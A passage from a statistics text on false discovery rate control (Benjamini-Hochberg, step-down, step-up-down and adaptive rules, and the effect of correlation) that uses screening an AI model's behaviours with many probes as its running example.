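Suppose a team screens 1,000 behaviours at α = 0.1. BH's critical values are 0.0001, 0.0002 and so on, and a team member objects that a p-value of 0.0008 is surely worth reporting even if nothing else turns up. The team decides to flag whatever BH flags plus anything with a p-value of 0.001 or less. This is a step-up rule with critical values

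t_k = max(0.0001k, 0.001).

The ratio t_k/k is 0.001 at k = 1, ten times BH's ratio. It falls to 0.0001 at k = 10 and stays there, so undetectable flaws are the worst case.

To check the rule, the team simulates a model with 100 obvious flaws and 900 true nulls. R is then at least 101, and in that range Rule A and BH have the same critical values. The FDR is 900 × 0.0001 = 0.09, so the rule passes.

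If a model has no flaws, one p-value in a thousand falls below 0.001 by chance, so the team should expect one such result per screen. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63. Every result on the list is a false discovery, so the FDR is also 0.63, more than six times the promised level.

A few obvious flaws bring the FDR down quickly. It is 0.37 with one, about 0.14 with five, and 0.099 with nine, the same as BH's. The extra false alarms remain in most of these cases, but true discoveries make them a smaller share of all discoveries. Rule A is therefore most misleading for a good model, where an audit team would most want to avoid false accusations.

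### Rule B: be more lenient after 50 flags

Another team reasons that a model with more than 50 flagged behaviours is clearly in bad shape, and that a few more false leads would do little harm. It keeps BH's critical values up to rank 50 and doubles them after that:

t_k = 0.0001k for k ≤ 50, and t_k = 0.0002k for k > 50.

The ratio jumps from 0.0001 to 0.0002 at rank 51 and never falls. Strong flaws are now the worst case.

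If the model has no flaws, the rule almost never reaches rank 51. About ten of the 1,000 p-values would fall below t_51 = 0.0102 by chance, but the rule needs 51. The doubled part of the list has practically no effect, and the FDR is 0.10.

With 50 obvious flaws, replacing one null's p-value with 0 makes 51 zeros, so R is at least 51. The ratio is then always 0.0002, and the FDR is 950 × 0.0002 = 0.19. A typical list has about 62 entries, of which 12 are false. BH would give a list of about 55 entries, of which five are false.

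The doubling also means that each additional flag raises the cut-off by 0.0002 instead of 0.0001. The higher cut-off flags more true nulls, which raise it again. The total settles at 62 flags because each flag leads to only about 0.19 more on average.

### A fixed cut-off

The naive cut-off of 0.01 from the first section fits the same pattern. As a step-up rule, it has t_k = 0.01 for every k, so its ratio t_k/k is 0.01/k, which decreases as k increases.

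With 900 true nulls and 100 obvious flaws, about nine nulls fall below the cut-off of 0.01, and they make up about 8% of a list of 109 discoveries. If the rule never flags the 100 flaws, every discovery is false, so the FDR equals the chance of at least one false discovery, 1 − 0.99^900, which is above 0.999. If the flaws instead have uniform p-values, they add one true discovery per run on average, and the FDR is 0.90.

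At α = 0.1 this cut-off is adequate only if the model has at least about 82 obvious flaws. A team that calibrated it on a badly flawed model would lose the guarantee as the model improved.

The table compares the rules in five situations, all with 1,000 independent probes.

| Flaws in the model | BH | Rule A | Rule B | Fixed cut-off 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
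| 50 obvious | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 100 obvious | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 100 with uniform p-values | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 100 that no rule flags | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Rule A keeps the FDR within the promised level in a simulation with 100 obvious flaws but exceeds it in a simulation of a flawless model, and Rule B does the reverse. Neither simulation is the conservative choice in general, so a team that runs only one can approve a rule whose real FDR is nearly double the promised level, or worse.

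### How many situations a team has to check

Theorem 5.3 compares flaws of different strengths for a fixed number of true nulls, m0. The team does not know m0 either, so it also has to find the worst-case value of m0.

If the ratio never rises, the worst case for a given number of flaws is that the rule never flags any of them. Every non-empty list is then entirely false, so the FDR is the chance that the rule flags at least one true null. Replacing the undetectable flaws with true nulls can only increase that chance, so the worst case overall is a model with no flaws. A single simulation of that case gives the highest FDR the rule can have with independent probes, which is 0.63 for Rule A.

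When the ratio never falls, the team has more to check. As Finner and colleagues note, it can consider only Dirac-uniform configurations, but it has to consider every possible number of true nulls. Under Rule B, the FDR is 0.098 with 20 obvious flaws, about 0.15 with 40, and peaks at 0.19 with just under 50. It then falls as the number of true nulls shrinks and is back at 0.10 with 500 flaws, so a spot check with 20 obvious flaws, or with 600, would miss the problem.

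The peak can be far from where a team would think to look. Heesen and Janssen calculated the FDR for 300 tests at α = 0.05 with the critical values

t_k = αk / (m + 1 − (1 − α)k),

whose ratio rises smoothly along the list. The highest FDR is 0.062, and it occurs with only 32 true nulls and 268 obvious effects. They then stopped the ratio from rising any further after rank 223. The peak dropped to 0.0501, and its location moved to 100 true nulls.

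All these results assume independence. Benjamini and Yekutieli mention an earlier method by Troendle for calculating critical values for equally correlated tests. Troendle assumed that infinitely strong effects are the worst case, but Benjamini and Yekutieli had no version of their theorem that would justify this for correlated tests.

### A quick upper bound

A team can also get a rough answer without any simulation. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so

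FDR ≤ m0 × max(t_k/k),

where the maximum is over all ranks k. In the same way, the FDR is at least m0 times the smallest ratio. Heesen and Janssen prove both bounds for independent tests, and show that the upper one also holds under a form of positive dependence.

For Rule B with 950 true nulls, the upper bound is 950 × 0.0002 = 0.19, which is exactly the FDR with 50 obvious flaws. For Rule A with 900 true nulls, the bound is 900 × 0.001 = 0.9, well above the true worst case of 0.59. The bound is loose for Rule A because the ratio is highest only at k = 1, and R is often 2 or 3 even without detectable flaws. The bound is close to the true worst case when R can be made to fall almost always at the ranks with the highest ratio.

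The bound is of limited use in designing rules because it can guarantee an FDR of at most α only for rules whose critical values never exceed BH's. Since m0 could be as large as m, the guarantee requires m × t_k/k ≤ α for every k, which means t_k ≤ αk/m, BH's critical value. If the second team repairs Rule B by running it at α = 0.05, the bound is 0.1, as required. But BH at 0.1 flags everything the repaired rule flags and sometimes more, because the repaired rule's critical values are half of BH's up to rank 50 and equal to BH's after that.

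### Whether any step-up rule can be more lenient than BH

This suggests that BH may be the most lenient step-up rule that controls the FDR. *On optimality of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for the false discovery rate* (2008) shows that no step-up rule with FDR control has larger critical values than BH at any rank. The result applies only to rules that keep the FDR at or below α for every set of tests that meets the paper's dependence condition, including many sets of correlated tests. That condition is weaker than positive regression dependence, the form of positive dependence under which BH was already known to be valid.

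If the rule has to work only for independent probes, the claim is false, and two probes are enough to show it. Take α = 0.1 and the critical values 0.0375 and 0.2, against BH's 0.05 and 0.1. The ratio rises from 0.0375 to 0.1, so obvious flaws are the worst case. With one true null and one obvious flaw, the FDR is 0.2/2 = 0.1. With two true nulls, the formula gives

FDR = 2 × [0.0375 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2] = 0.1.

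The rule therefore controls the FDR at 0.1 whenever the probes are independent, although its second critical value is twice BH's. It flags both probes if their p-values are 0.12 and 0.15, where BH flags neither. But it does not flag a probe with a p-value of 0.04 when the other probe's p-value is large, and BH does.

Correlation removes this advantage. Suppose both nulls are true and the two probes always have the same p-value. The rule flags both whenever that p-value is at most 0.2, so its FDR is 0.2. In general, when there are no flaws and the tests are perfectly correlated, the FDR of a step-up rule is its last critical value, t_m (Roquain and Villers). A rule therefore controls the FDR at α in this case only if t_m is at most α, which is BH's last critical value.

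Heesen and Janssen work out which step-up rules control the FDR under independence alone when the ratio t_k/k never falls as k increases. In a model with no flaws, the FDR is m × E[t_R/R]. The ratio is smallest at k = 1, so the FDR is at least m × t_1, and controlling it requires t_1 ≤ α/m. If t_1 equals α/m and the ratio rises at any later rank, the average ratio is slightly above α/m and the FDR is slightly above α. BH is therefore the only rule in this class that can start at α/m and still control the FDR, and any other must be stricter than BH on a lone finding.

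Rule B fails this test because it starts at BH's first critical value and later exceeds BH's line, so it cannot control the FDR at 0.1. In a flawless model, its FDR exceeds 0.1 by far too little for a simulation to detect, but that is still enough to rule out control. The excess becomes detectable when the model has obvious flaws.

There is also an upper limit at every later rank. Suppose a model has j − 1 obvious flaws and m + 1 − j true nulls. R is then at least j, the ratio is at least t_j/j, and the FDR is at least (m + 1 − j) × t_j/j. FDR control therefore requires

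t_j ≤ αj / (m + 1 − j).

With 1,000 probes and α = 0.1, this limit is 0.0054 at rank 51, compared with 0.0051 for BH. At rank 501 it is 0.1002, twice BH's 0.0501. Meeting the limit at every rank does not guarantee control, but the limit leaves a rule for independent probes little room to improve on BH when few behaviours are flawed, and much more when half of them are.

The reduction in the early critical values can be very small. For ten tests at α = 0.05, Heesen and Janssen consider the critical values 0.05k/(11 − ak) and find that the worst-case FDR is exactly 0.05 when a is about 0.92. The first critical value is then 0.00496, less than 1% below BH's 0.005, and the last is about 0.28, more than five times BH's 0.05. A team with independent probes and many suspected flaws loses almost nothing by using such a rule instead of BH. But if the ten tests were perfectly correlated and all the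 nulls were true, the rule's FDR would be about 0.28.

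## Step-down, step-up-down and adaptive rules

With α = 0.1 and half the behaviours flawed, BH has an FDR of 0.05, so the team could have flagged more behaviours while keeping the FDR within 0.1. To do this, a rule can start its search somewhere other than the largest p-value, which allows more lenient critical values, or it can estimate the number of true nulls from the data and raise the level accordingly. Changing the starting point also changes which flaws are the worst case.

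### Starting the search at another rank

A step-down rule starts at the smallest p-value and moves up the list as long as each p-value meets its critical value. It stops at the first failure and flags everything before it. A step-up-down rule starts at a rank the team fixes in advance. If the p-value at that rank meets its critical value, the rule continues through the larger p-values until one fails. Otherwise, it goes back through the smaller ones until one meets its critical value. Starting at rank 1 gives the step-down rule, and starting at rank m gives the step-up rule.

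In the ten-probe example from the first section, the p-values at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5 meet the BH critical values and the others fail. A step-down search stops at rank 4, where the p-value of 0.041 is just above the critical value of 0.04, and flags three behaviours. A search that starts at rank 4 fails there, steps back to rank 3 and also flags three. A search that starts at rank 5 succeeds there, fails at rank 6 and flags five, as BH does, and searches that start at any later rank also flag five.

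A step-down rule never flags a p-value that misses its own critical value, so it does not flag the fourth behaviour just because the fifth meets its critical value. It is also less affected by correlation. Roquain and Villers calculate that if a model has no flaws and all its p-values are identical, the FDR is t_1 for a step-down rule and t_m for a step-up rule. With BH's critical values, 1,000 probes and α = 0.1, these are 0.0001 and 0.1.

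The step-down version never flags more behaviours than the step-up version, and it may flag fewer. For a flawless model with independent probes, the difference in FDR is small. The step-down version flags something with probability 1 − (1 − α/m)^m, which is about 0.095 at α = 0.1. The main reason to use the step-down version is that some useful critical values do not work with the step-up search.

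### The asymptotically optimal rejection curve

Finner and colleagues looked for critical values that use up the whole allowance when flaws are obvious. Take a very large screen in the Dirac-uniform configuration, and let ζ be the share of true nulls. A cut-off t flags all the flaws, which are a share 1 − ζ of the behaviours, and a share ζt of false alarms. The false discovery proportion is therefore

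ζt / (1 − ζ + ζt).

Setting this equal to α gives the cut-off t = α(1 − ζ) / (ζ(1 − α)), at which the rule flags a share (1 − ζ)/(1 − α) of all behaviours. The team does not know ζ, but it can see what share it flags. Eliminating ζ from the two expressions gives a critical value for every rank:

t_k = αk / (m − (1 − α)k).

These values come from the asymptotically optimal rejection curve. No step-up rule with a fixed curve can be more lenient at any point and still keep its FDR at or below α as the number of tests grows.

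With α = 0.1 and half the behaviours flawed, the new cut-off is 0.111, about twice BH's 0.053. With 2% flawed, the new cut-off is 0.00227 and BH's is 0.00222, so a red team that expects few flaws gains almost nothing from the new cut-off.

The formula fails in a plain step-up rule because its last critical value is exactly 1. The search starts at the largest p-value, which is always at most 1, so the rule flags every behaviour and the FDR is m0/m. The last critical value is so high because flagging every behaviour is acceptable when at most a share α of them are true nulls, but a step-up search checks only the largest p-value before flagging them all.

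Finner and colleagues propose three fixes. A step-up-down search starts below the top rank. An adjusted step-up rule follows the curve up to some rank and then uses critical values proportional to k, so that the last one is well below 1. A truncated step-up rule caps the critical values at a constant. With independent probes and uniform null p-values, the worst-case FDR of each rule approaches a limit of at most α as the number of tests grows.

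These rules can exceed the target FDR in a screen of limited size. For 100 tests at α = 0.05, Finner and colleagues calculated the FDR of an adjusted rule whose critical values end at 0.5. They assumed that every false hypothesis had a p-value of 0, which is called the Dirac-uniform configuration. The FDR exceeded 0.05 when between 65 and 88 of the hypotheses were false, and it peaked at 0.058. With 500 or 1,000 tests the excess was small. They regard this configuration as unrealistically bad and consider the curve safe in practice from about 500 tests. The configuration is less unrealistic for a flaw screen, because a blatant flaw can have a p-value of practically 0, but few models will have flaws in two-thirds of the behaviours tested.

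Strict control takes a small correction, which adds a constant β to the denominator:

t_k = αk / (m + β − (1 − α)k).

Gavrilov, Benjamini and Sarkar proved that β = 1 is enough to control the FDR in a step-down search with independent p-values. A step-up search needs a larger β, which is 1.76 for 100 tests at α = 0.05. The critical values with β = 1 gave Heesen and Janssen's step-up rule a peak FDR of 0.062 at α = 0.05, so the direction of the search can decide whether a set of critical values controls the FDR.

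### Why the step-up formula becomes an upper bound

The exact formula for step-up rules came from replacing one true null's p-value with 0 and letting R be the number of flags after the change. A step-up rule flags that null exactly when its real p-value is at most t_R. If a step-down rule flags the null, its real p-value is also at most t_R, and the rule makes R flags with the real p-value too. But a null whose real p-value is below t_R can go unflagged if the search stops before reaching it.

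For example, take two probes with p-values 0.06 and 0.07, and critical values 0.05 and 0.1. A step-down search fails at rank 1 and flags nothing. If we replace 0.06 with 0, the search passes both ranks, so R = 2 and t_R = 0.1. The original p-value of 0.06 is below 0.1, but the rule did not flag it.

Since some flags go missing in this way and none appear, the formula for independent probes becomes an inequality, which also holds for every step-up-down rule:

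FDR ≤ m0 × E[t_R/R].

With BH's critical values, t_R/R is always α/m, so the FDR is at most αm0/m wherever the search starts. Finner and colleagues proved that if t_k/k never falls as k grows, a step-up-down rule has an FDR no higher than the step-up rule with the same critical values. Starting at a higher rank never shortens the list, so the step-up search has the largest R and the largest average t_R/R. The formula is exact for the step-up search, so this largest average gives the step-up rule's actual FDR, which the step-up-down rule can't exceed.

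If t_k/k sometimes falls as k increases, the step-down rule can have a higher FDR than the step-up rule. Blanchard and colleagues give an extreme case with ten tests, three of them real effects whose p-values are always 1. The last critical value is 1 and the other nine equal a constant c. The step-up rule flags everything, so its FDR is 0.7. The step-down rule flags only false alarms, so its FDR is the probability that it flags anything, 1 − (1 − c)^7, which is above 0.7 once c exceeds 0.158.

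### Worst cases for step-down rules

Stronger flaws can affect a step-down search in two ways, because they change both the length of the list and the chance that the search stops early. With one true null, one flaw and BH's critical values at α = 0.1, the FDR of the step-down rule is

0.05 − 0.025 × P(the flaw's p-value is between 0.05 and 0.1).

A flaw with a p-value in that range is too weak to get the search past rank 1 but strong enough to join the list at rank 2. An obvious flaw never has a p-value in that range, so the false discovery rate reaches its maximum of 0.05. If the flaw's p-value is uniform, the rate is 0.04875.

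Roquain and Villers proved that obvious flaws (the Dirac-uniform configuration) are the worst case for a class of step-down rules. In their model, each behaviour is flawless with a fixed probability, the probes are independent, and the density of a flaw's p-value never increases as the p-value grows. The result holds for critical values t_k that meet the following condition. When a search has reached rank k and the other m − k p-values are uniform between t_k and 1, the average of t_k/L never falls as k grows, where L is the length of the final list.

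BH's critical values satisfy the condition for every m and α. Roquain and Villers checked the values with β = 1 for 24 combinations of m and α, with 5 to 100 tests and α from 0.01 to 0.9. The condition held in all 24, but they have no general proof.

Neither their condition nor a rising ratio t_k/k implies the other. For 50 tests with t_k = 0.9 × (k/50)^0.9, the ratio falls with k, so the step-up rule has its highest FDR when flaws are as faint as the model allows. The step-down rule with the same critical values has its highest FDR when flaws are obvious. A team that switches from step-up to step-down, or the reverse, may have to replace the simulation behind its guarantee.

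### The counterexample for step-up-down rules

For starting ranks between 1 and m, Blanchard and colleagues knew only a limiting result. If t_k/k never falls and the share of behaviours flagged converges as the screen grows, then for any flaws, the excess of the FDR over the Dirac-uniform value shrinks to zero. With BH's critical values, it seemed natural to expect no excess at any screen size, because obvious flaws are a worst case for both the step-up version, where all flaws give the same FDR, and the step-down version. A step-up-down rule acts as one or the other, depending on whether the p-value at its starting rank passes.

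Blanchard and colleagues disproved this conjecture by exact calculation. They took ten tests with seven true nulls, BH's critical values at α = 0.5, and starting ranks 4, 5, 6 and 7. At each rank, the FDR is higher when the three flaws have uniform p-values than when their p-values are 0. Independent simulations matched the calculated curves.

The size of the gap is easy to work out for starting rank 5:

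| The three flaws | FDR at α = 0.5 | FDR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious (p-value 0) | 0.3361 | 0.0698 |
| Uniform p-values | 0.3467 | 0.0700 |
| BH's bound αm0/m | 0.35 | 0.07 |

With the uniform flaws, all ten p-values behave alike, so the FDR is 0.7 times the chance of flagging anything, which is 0.495 at α = 0.5.

With BH's critical values, the FDR can differ from αm0/m only because nulls with p-values below t_R sometimes go unflagged. This can happen only when the search moves through the larger p-values and stops early. The search continues step-down if the p-value at rank 5 meets its critical value, which at α = 0.5 happens 56% of the time when the flaws are obvious and 8% of the time when they are uniform. With uniform flaws, the rule therefore behaves like BH the other 92% of the time, and its FDR stays close to BH's.

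By the same reasoning, uniform flaws need not be the worst case. If the rule never flags the three flaws, the FDR at α = 0.5 is 0.3497.

### How large the error can be

Blanchard and colleagues also bounded the gap. For a step-up-down rule with BH's critical values or the optimal curve, the FDR for any flaws exceeds the Dirac-uniform FDR by at most an amount of order

√(log m / m) / (1 − ζ),

where ζ is again the share of true nulls. The result assumes that ζ is above α, since a team could otherwise flag everything and still have at most a share α of false discoveries. It also needs the expression itself to shrink to zero as m grows, and for the optimal curve the starting rank must not be too close to the top.

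The factor 1/(1 − ζ) makes the bound weak when flaws are rare. With 5,000 probes and α = 0.1, the explicit version for BH's critical values allows an excess of about 0.006 if half the behaviours are flawed. With only 100 flaws it allows about 0.13, which is more than α. The proof relies on the length of the list being almost constant from run to run, and chance affects a short list more. The true gap is probably far smaller than the bound. Calculations by Blanchard and colleagues show it shrinking as α falls and as the number of tests rises from 10 to 100. They conclude that obvious flaws are almost, but not exactly, the worst case.

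### What the counterexample breaks

Step-up-down rules with BH's critical values still satisfy FDR ≤ αm0/m. Both values at α = 0.5 are below 0.35. The limiting guarantees for the optimal curve also still hold, because Finner and colleagues derived them from the upper bound without assuming that obvious flaws give the highest FDR.

The problem arises when a team sets its level by simulating only obvious flaws. Suppose it wants an FDR of at most 0.34 in the ten-test setting and starts at rank 5. The simulation gives 0.336, so the team accepts the rule, but the FDR with faint flaws is 0.347. At α = 0.1 the same mistake understates the FDR by less than 0.0002, which is too little for most simulations to detect. The risk is greater for custom critical values with a rising ratio, because αm0/m no longer bounds the FDR.

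A team can avoid the problem without simulating every kind of flaw by using Finner and colleagues' bound, which is computed under the Dirac-uniform configuration. For each possible m0, the team sets the p-values of all the flaws and one true null to 0, runs the rule, and records t_R/R instead of the false discovery proportion. If the probes are independent and t_k/k never falls as k increases, m0 times the average of t_R/R is an upper bound on the FDR for flaws of any strength.

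### A general test for a rule

Many teams will use a procedure that is not a search through a fixed list of critical values at all. Blanchard and Roquain (2008), in *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control*, give a test that does not depend on how the procedure finds its list. A rule keeps BH's bound of αm0/m if it meets two requirements:

- It is self-consistent, which means that whenever it flags R behaviours, each of their p-values is at most αR/m.
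- The number of flags never rises when a p-value rises.

The probes must be independent or satisfy positive regression dependence (PRDS). In the ten-probe example, the three smallest p-values form a self-consistent list because the largest of them, 0.019, is below 0.03. The five smallest also form one, but the four smallest do not because 0.041 is above 0.04.

In the proof, each true null adds to the FDR the average of 1/R, counted as zero when the rule doesn't flag that null. Self-consistency means that the rule flags the null only if its p-value p is at most αR/m. If the probes are independent, we can hold all the other p-values fixed and let p* be the largest value of p that still satisfies p ≤ αR/m. R is at least mp*/α at p*, and at least as large for any smaller p. So 1/R is at most α/(mp*) whenever p ≤ p*, which has probability at most p*. Each true null therefore adds at most α/m to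 the FDR, and all m0 of them add at most αm0/m.

The second requirement is easy to break by accident. Suppose a team runs two probes at α = 0.1. If probe A has a p-value of 0.05 or less, the team reports A alone so that it can focus on what looks like a clear flaw. Otherwise it applies BH to both. Every list it can produce is self-consistent. Now let A be a true null and B an obvious flaw. With probability 0.05, the team reports A alone, and the whole list is false. With probability 0.05, A's p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.1, so the team reports both, and half the list is false. The FDR is therefore 0.075, whereas applying BH every time would give 0.05. The rule breaks the second requirement because raising A's p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 lengthens the list from one entry to two.

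All step-up-down rules with BH's critical values pass the test. *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* proves the same bound for any self-consistent cut-off that never increases when a p-value increases.

The test also lets a team favour some probes. Before seeing the data, the team gives each probe a weight, with weights that average 1, and replaces αR/m with αR/m times the weight. In the screen of 5,000 probes with 50 responses each, suppose 500 probes concern dangerous behaviour and get a weight of 8, while the other 4,500 get 2/9. A lone dangerous flaw then needs five bad responses to be detected instead of six, and a lone ordinary flaw needs seven. The FDR is still at most α. Blanchard and Roquain also allow a weighted FDR, in which false discoveries about some behaviours count more than those about others.

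This test cannot justify a longer list than BH's, because BH flags every behaviour that belongs to any self-consistent list. *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model* (2025), which covers rules for probes with a known pattern of dependence, describes BH as the most liberal self-consistent procedure. A rule that fails the test may still control the FDR, but showing this requires a different proof. For example, the step-down rule with β = 1 can flag p-values above αR/m and still controls the FDR for independent probes.

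### Estimating the number of true nulls

If a team knew m0, it could run BH at level αm/m0 and have an FDR of exactly α with independent, uniform null p-values. Adaptive rules estimate m0/m from the data. The best-known estimate, due to Storey, counts the p-values above some value λ between 0 and 1:

π̂0 = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ)).

Real flaws rarely have large p-values, so most p-values above λ belong to true nulls, and about m0(1 − λ) of the m0 true nulls fall in that range. The team then runs BH at level α/π̂0, where π̂0 is the estimated share of true nulls. With 5,000 probes, half of them on flawed behaviours, π̂0 is about 0.5 and the level doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. If 2% of the probes are on flawed behaviours, the level rises only to about 0.102.

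For independent probes the FDR is at most α, for any λ fixed in advance. Gao and Roquain (2026), in *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection*, give the general bound behind this. If the estimate never falls when a p-value rises, then

FDR ≤ (α/m) × the sum, over all true nulls, of E[1/π̂0],

where the expectation for each null uses the data with that null's p-value set to 0. In Storey's formula this leaves 1 plus the number of other p-values above λ. Among the m0 − 1 other true nulls, that number is binomial if their p-values are uniform, and the average of 1/(1 + count) is at most 1/(m0(1 − λ)). So E[1/π̂0] is at most m/m0, and the sum gives α. Null p-values that tend to be larger than uniform only lower the FDR. The "+1" makes the argument work, and it also prevents division by zero when no p-value is above λ.

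The gain from an adaptive rule depends on how many behaviours are flawed. *Adaptive FDR control under independence and dependence* (Blanchard and Roquain, 2007) mentions studies that first select groups of hypotheses likely to contain real effects. A red team does something similar when it re-tests its flagged behaviours on fresh responses. If 90 of 100 flagged behaviours are real flaws, BH at α = 0.1 has an FDR of 0.01, and an adaptive rule can be much more lenient.

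A first screen based on counts can lose power instead. With 50 responses per probe and a tolerated rate of 1%, a probe with no bad responses has a p-value of 1. If 4,900 of the 5,000 behaviours produce no bad responses, their p-values are all above λ = 0.5 and the estimate is about 1.96. BH then runs at level 0.051 instead of 0.1. The rule is still valid but stricter than ordinary BH. With λ = 0.1, the estimate is 1.09 and the loss is small.

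### Other adaptive rules on the same ten p-values

Two alternatives to Storey's adaptive rule control the FDR for independent probes. Benjamini, Krieger and Yekutieli first run BH at the reduced level α/(1 + α), which flags R1 behaviours. They then run it again at that level multiplied by m/(m − R1), as if every unflagged behaviour were a true null. Blanchard and Roquain's one-stage rule builds the adjustment into its step-up critical values, which are α × min(1, (1 − α)k/(m − k + 1)). These start slightly below BH's and never exceed α.

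| Rule at α = 0.1 | Flags among the ten probes |
|---|---|
| BH's critical values, step-down | 3 |
| BH | 5 |
| Blanchard and Roquain, one-stage | 7 |
| Two-stage BH | 7 |
| Storey with λ = 0.1 | 7 |
| Storey with λ = 0.5 | 10 |
| Optimal curve with β = 1, step-down | 10 |

Two of these rules flag a behaviour with a p-value of 0.500. For Storey's rule with λ = 0.5, no p-value is above 0.5, so the estimated proportion of true nulls is 0.2 and the level rises to 0.5. Ten probes are too few for a steady estimate. If the largest p-value were 0.501, the estimate would double and the rule would flag nine behaviours instead of ten.

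Flagging all ten is still consistent with the FDR criterion. If nine behaviours are flawed, adding the tenth makes the list 10% false at worst. But the guarantee covers the average share of false entries in the list, and the entry with the largest p-value may have little evidence behind it.

Mostow and Xiang (2026), in *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control*, study the chance that this last entry is false. In one simulated setting where half the nulls were true, BH's last discovery at level 0.2 was false more than half the time. The Support Line rule, an alternative, picks the k that maximises αk/m − p, where p is the k-th smallest p-value. For independent probes with uniform null p-values, the last entry on its list is false with probability αm0/m. At α = 0.1 it flags two of the ten behaviours. Mostow and Xiang also analyse a two-stage version that estimates m0 from the first run.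 This version keeps that probability at or below α when both stages run at α/(1 + α), and it flags three behaviours.

### Choosing λ when probes may be correlated

Statisticians often use λ = 0.5, but this is risky when p-values are positively correlated. For example, suppose a flawless model is tested with 1,000 probes whose p-values are all identical. Half the time, the shared p-value is at most 0.5, so no p-value is above λ, the estimate is 0.002, and the rule flags every probe. Because every flag is false, the FDR is 0.5. With λ = α = 0.1, the rule flags every probe only when the shared p-value is at most 0.1, so the FDR is 0.1.

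Less extreme correlation has the same effect, but milder. In Blanchard and Roquain's simulations, Storey's rule with λ = 0.5 was very unstable under dependence, while λ = α gave the best overall combination of power and robustness. Mostow and Xiang found the same pattern for the Support Line rule with 64 tests, 16 of which were real effects. Neither result proves that λ = α is safe for every kind of correlation.

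Blanchard and Roquain proved that a different two-stage rule controls the false discovery rate under positive dependence. The rule improved on BH only when the first stage flagged a large share of the tests, typically more than 60%, and they do not recommend it in practice. For a screen with correlated tests and few flaws, ordinary BH is the better choice.

### Choosing λ from the data

A team cannot try several values of λ and keep the one that gives the longest list, because the proof assumes a fixed λ. Gao and Roquain's min-Storey rule takes the smallest estimate over a range of λ, but multiplies it by a correction factor to account for the choice. Simulation gives the factor in advance, and it approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. The smallest estimate never falls when a p-value rises, so the general bound applies and the FDR is at most α. The range includes λ = 0, where the estimate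 before correction is 1, and this limits the loss that a flawless count-based screen would have with λ = 0.5.

Their second rule, interval-min-Storey, counts the p-values inside an interval instead of all those above λ. This helps when some real effects have p-values near 1, as can happen if a one-sided test is run in the wrong direction. The rule needs null p-values that are either exactly uniform or conformal, which rules out the binomial tests in a flaw screen. A conformal p-value is based on the rank of a new item's score among the scores of known normal items. Conformal p-values are dependent because they share those normal items, but both new rules still control the FDR.

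In one of Gao and Roquain's examples, with 1,000 conformal p-values and half the nulls true, BH made 99.7 discoveries on average, Storey's rule 101 to 107 depending on λ, min-Storey 107.6, and interval-min-Storey 112.6. Even the best of these estimated the share of true nulls at 0.71 instead of 0.5, because many of the real effects were too weak to distinguish from nulls.

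## What correlation between probes does to the guarantee

Most of the results so far assume independent probes, but few real screens have them. A confusing phrase in a prompt template can raise the counts of two probes built from it. Scoring the same responses for many flaws can also correlate the probes, as can comparing every new model with one set of reference responses. A shared estimate of the judge's false-positive rate correlates all the p-values. A single defect, such as a weak habit of refusing, can also show up in dozens of behaviours at once. BH's theorem allows this last kind of correlation if it links only real flaws to one another, but correlation that involves the true nulls causes problems.

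Correlation concerns errors that would change if the team redrew its prompts or its calibration set. A judge that makes the same mistake in every run is biased, which makes the p-values invalid, and nothing in this section corrects for that bias.

### Positive dependence

The mildest departure from independence is positive regression dependence (PRDS). It requires that a larger p-value for a true null never makes large p-values elsewhere less likely. Formally, a set D of p-value lists is increasing if raising any p-value in a list in D keeps the list in D. PRDS holds if, for every increasing set D and every true null i, the probability that the list is in D, given p_i = u, never decreases as u rises.

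BH keeps its bound of αm0/m under PRDS. A true null adds to the FDR the sum over k of

(1/k) × P(p ≤ αk/m) × P(R = k, given p ≤ αk/m).

The first two factors multiply to at most α/m, so we only need to show that the conditional probabilities sum to at most 1. Each equals P(R ≤ k) − P(R ≤ k − 1), with both terms conditional on p ≤ αk/m. Under PRDS, the subtracted term is at least as large as it would be given p ≤ α(k − 1)/m. Replacing the term with this lower bound makes the sum telescope to at most 1.

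The general test for self-consistent rules by Blanchard and Roquain, described in the last section, works under PRDS for the same reason.

One-sided tests with jointly Gaussian statistics satisfy PRDS if every true null has a non-negative correlation with every other test. A shared set of reference responses tends to produce such correlations, but probes for opposite faults do not. If a team scores the same responses for refusing too often and for complying too readily, a response that counts towards one fault cannot count towards the other, so the two p-values tend to move in opposite directions. The team usually has to argue for PRDS from the design of the screen. Guo and Bhaskara Rao (2008), in *On control of the false discovery rate under no assumption of dependency*, consider it almost impossible to check such assumptions in genome studies, whether from biology or from data.

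### The harmonic factor

Two probes are enough to show how the FDR can rise without positive dependence. Let α = 0.1, and let one probe test a true null and the other a real flaw. Suppose the flaw's p-value is 1 whenever the null's p-value is at most 0.05, and 0 otherwise. BH then flags the null alone with probability 0.05. Also with probability 0.05, the null's p-value lies between 0.05 and 0.1 and BH flags both. The FDR is 0.05 + 0.05/2 = 0.075, against 0.05 for independent probes. It is higher because BH misses the flaw whenever the null's p-value is at most 0.05, and flagging the flaw in those cases would have halved the proportion of false discoveries.

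With m probes, divide the range from 0 to α into m slices of width α/m. A null whose p-value falls in slice j can be flagged only if the list has at least j entries, so it adds at most 1/j to the false discovery proportion. Summing over slices and over true nulls gives Benjamini and Yekutieli's bound for any dependence whatever:

FDR ≤ (αm0/m) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

The sum is about 7.5 for 1,000 probes, 9.1 for 5,000 and 9.8 for 10,000.

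Guo and Bhaskara Rao proved that the bound is sharp by constructing p-values that reach it. For a flawless model, with probability α/n for each n from 1 to m, their construction picks n probes at random, gives them a common p-value in slice n, and puts all other p-values above α. Each p-value is still uniform on its own, but BH flags something with probability α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), which is 0.91 for 5,000 probes and α = 0.1. No plausible screen behaves this way, and they accept a referee's remark that their example is very artificial.

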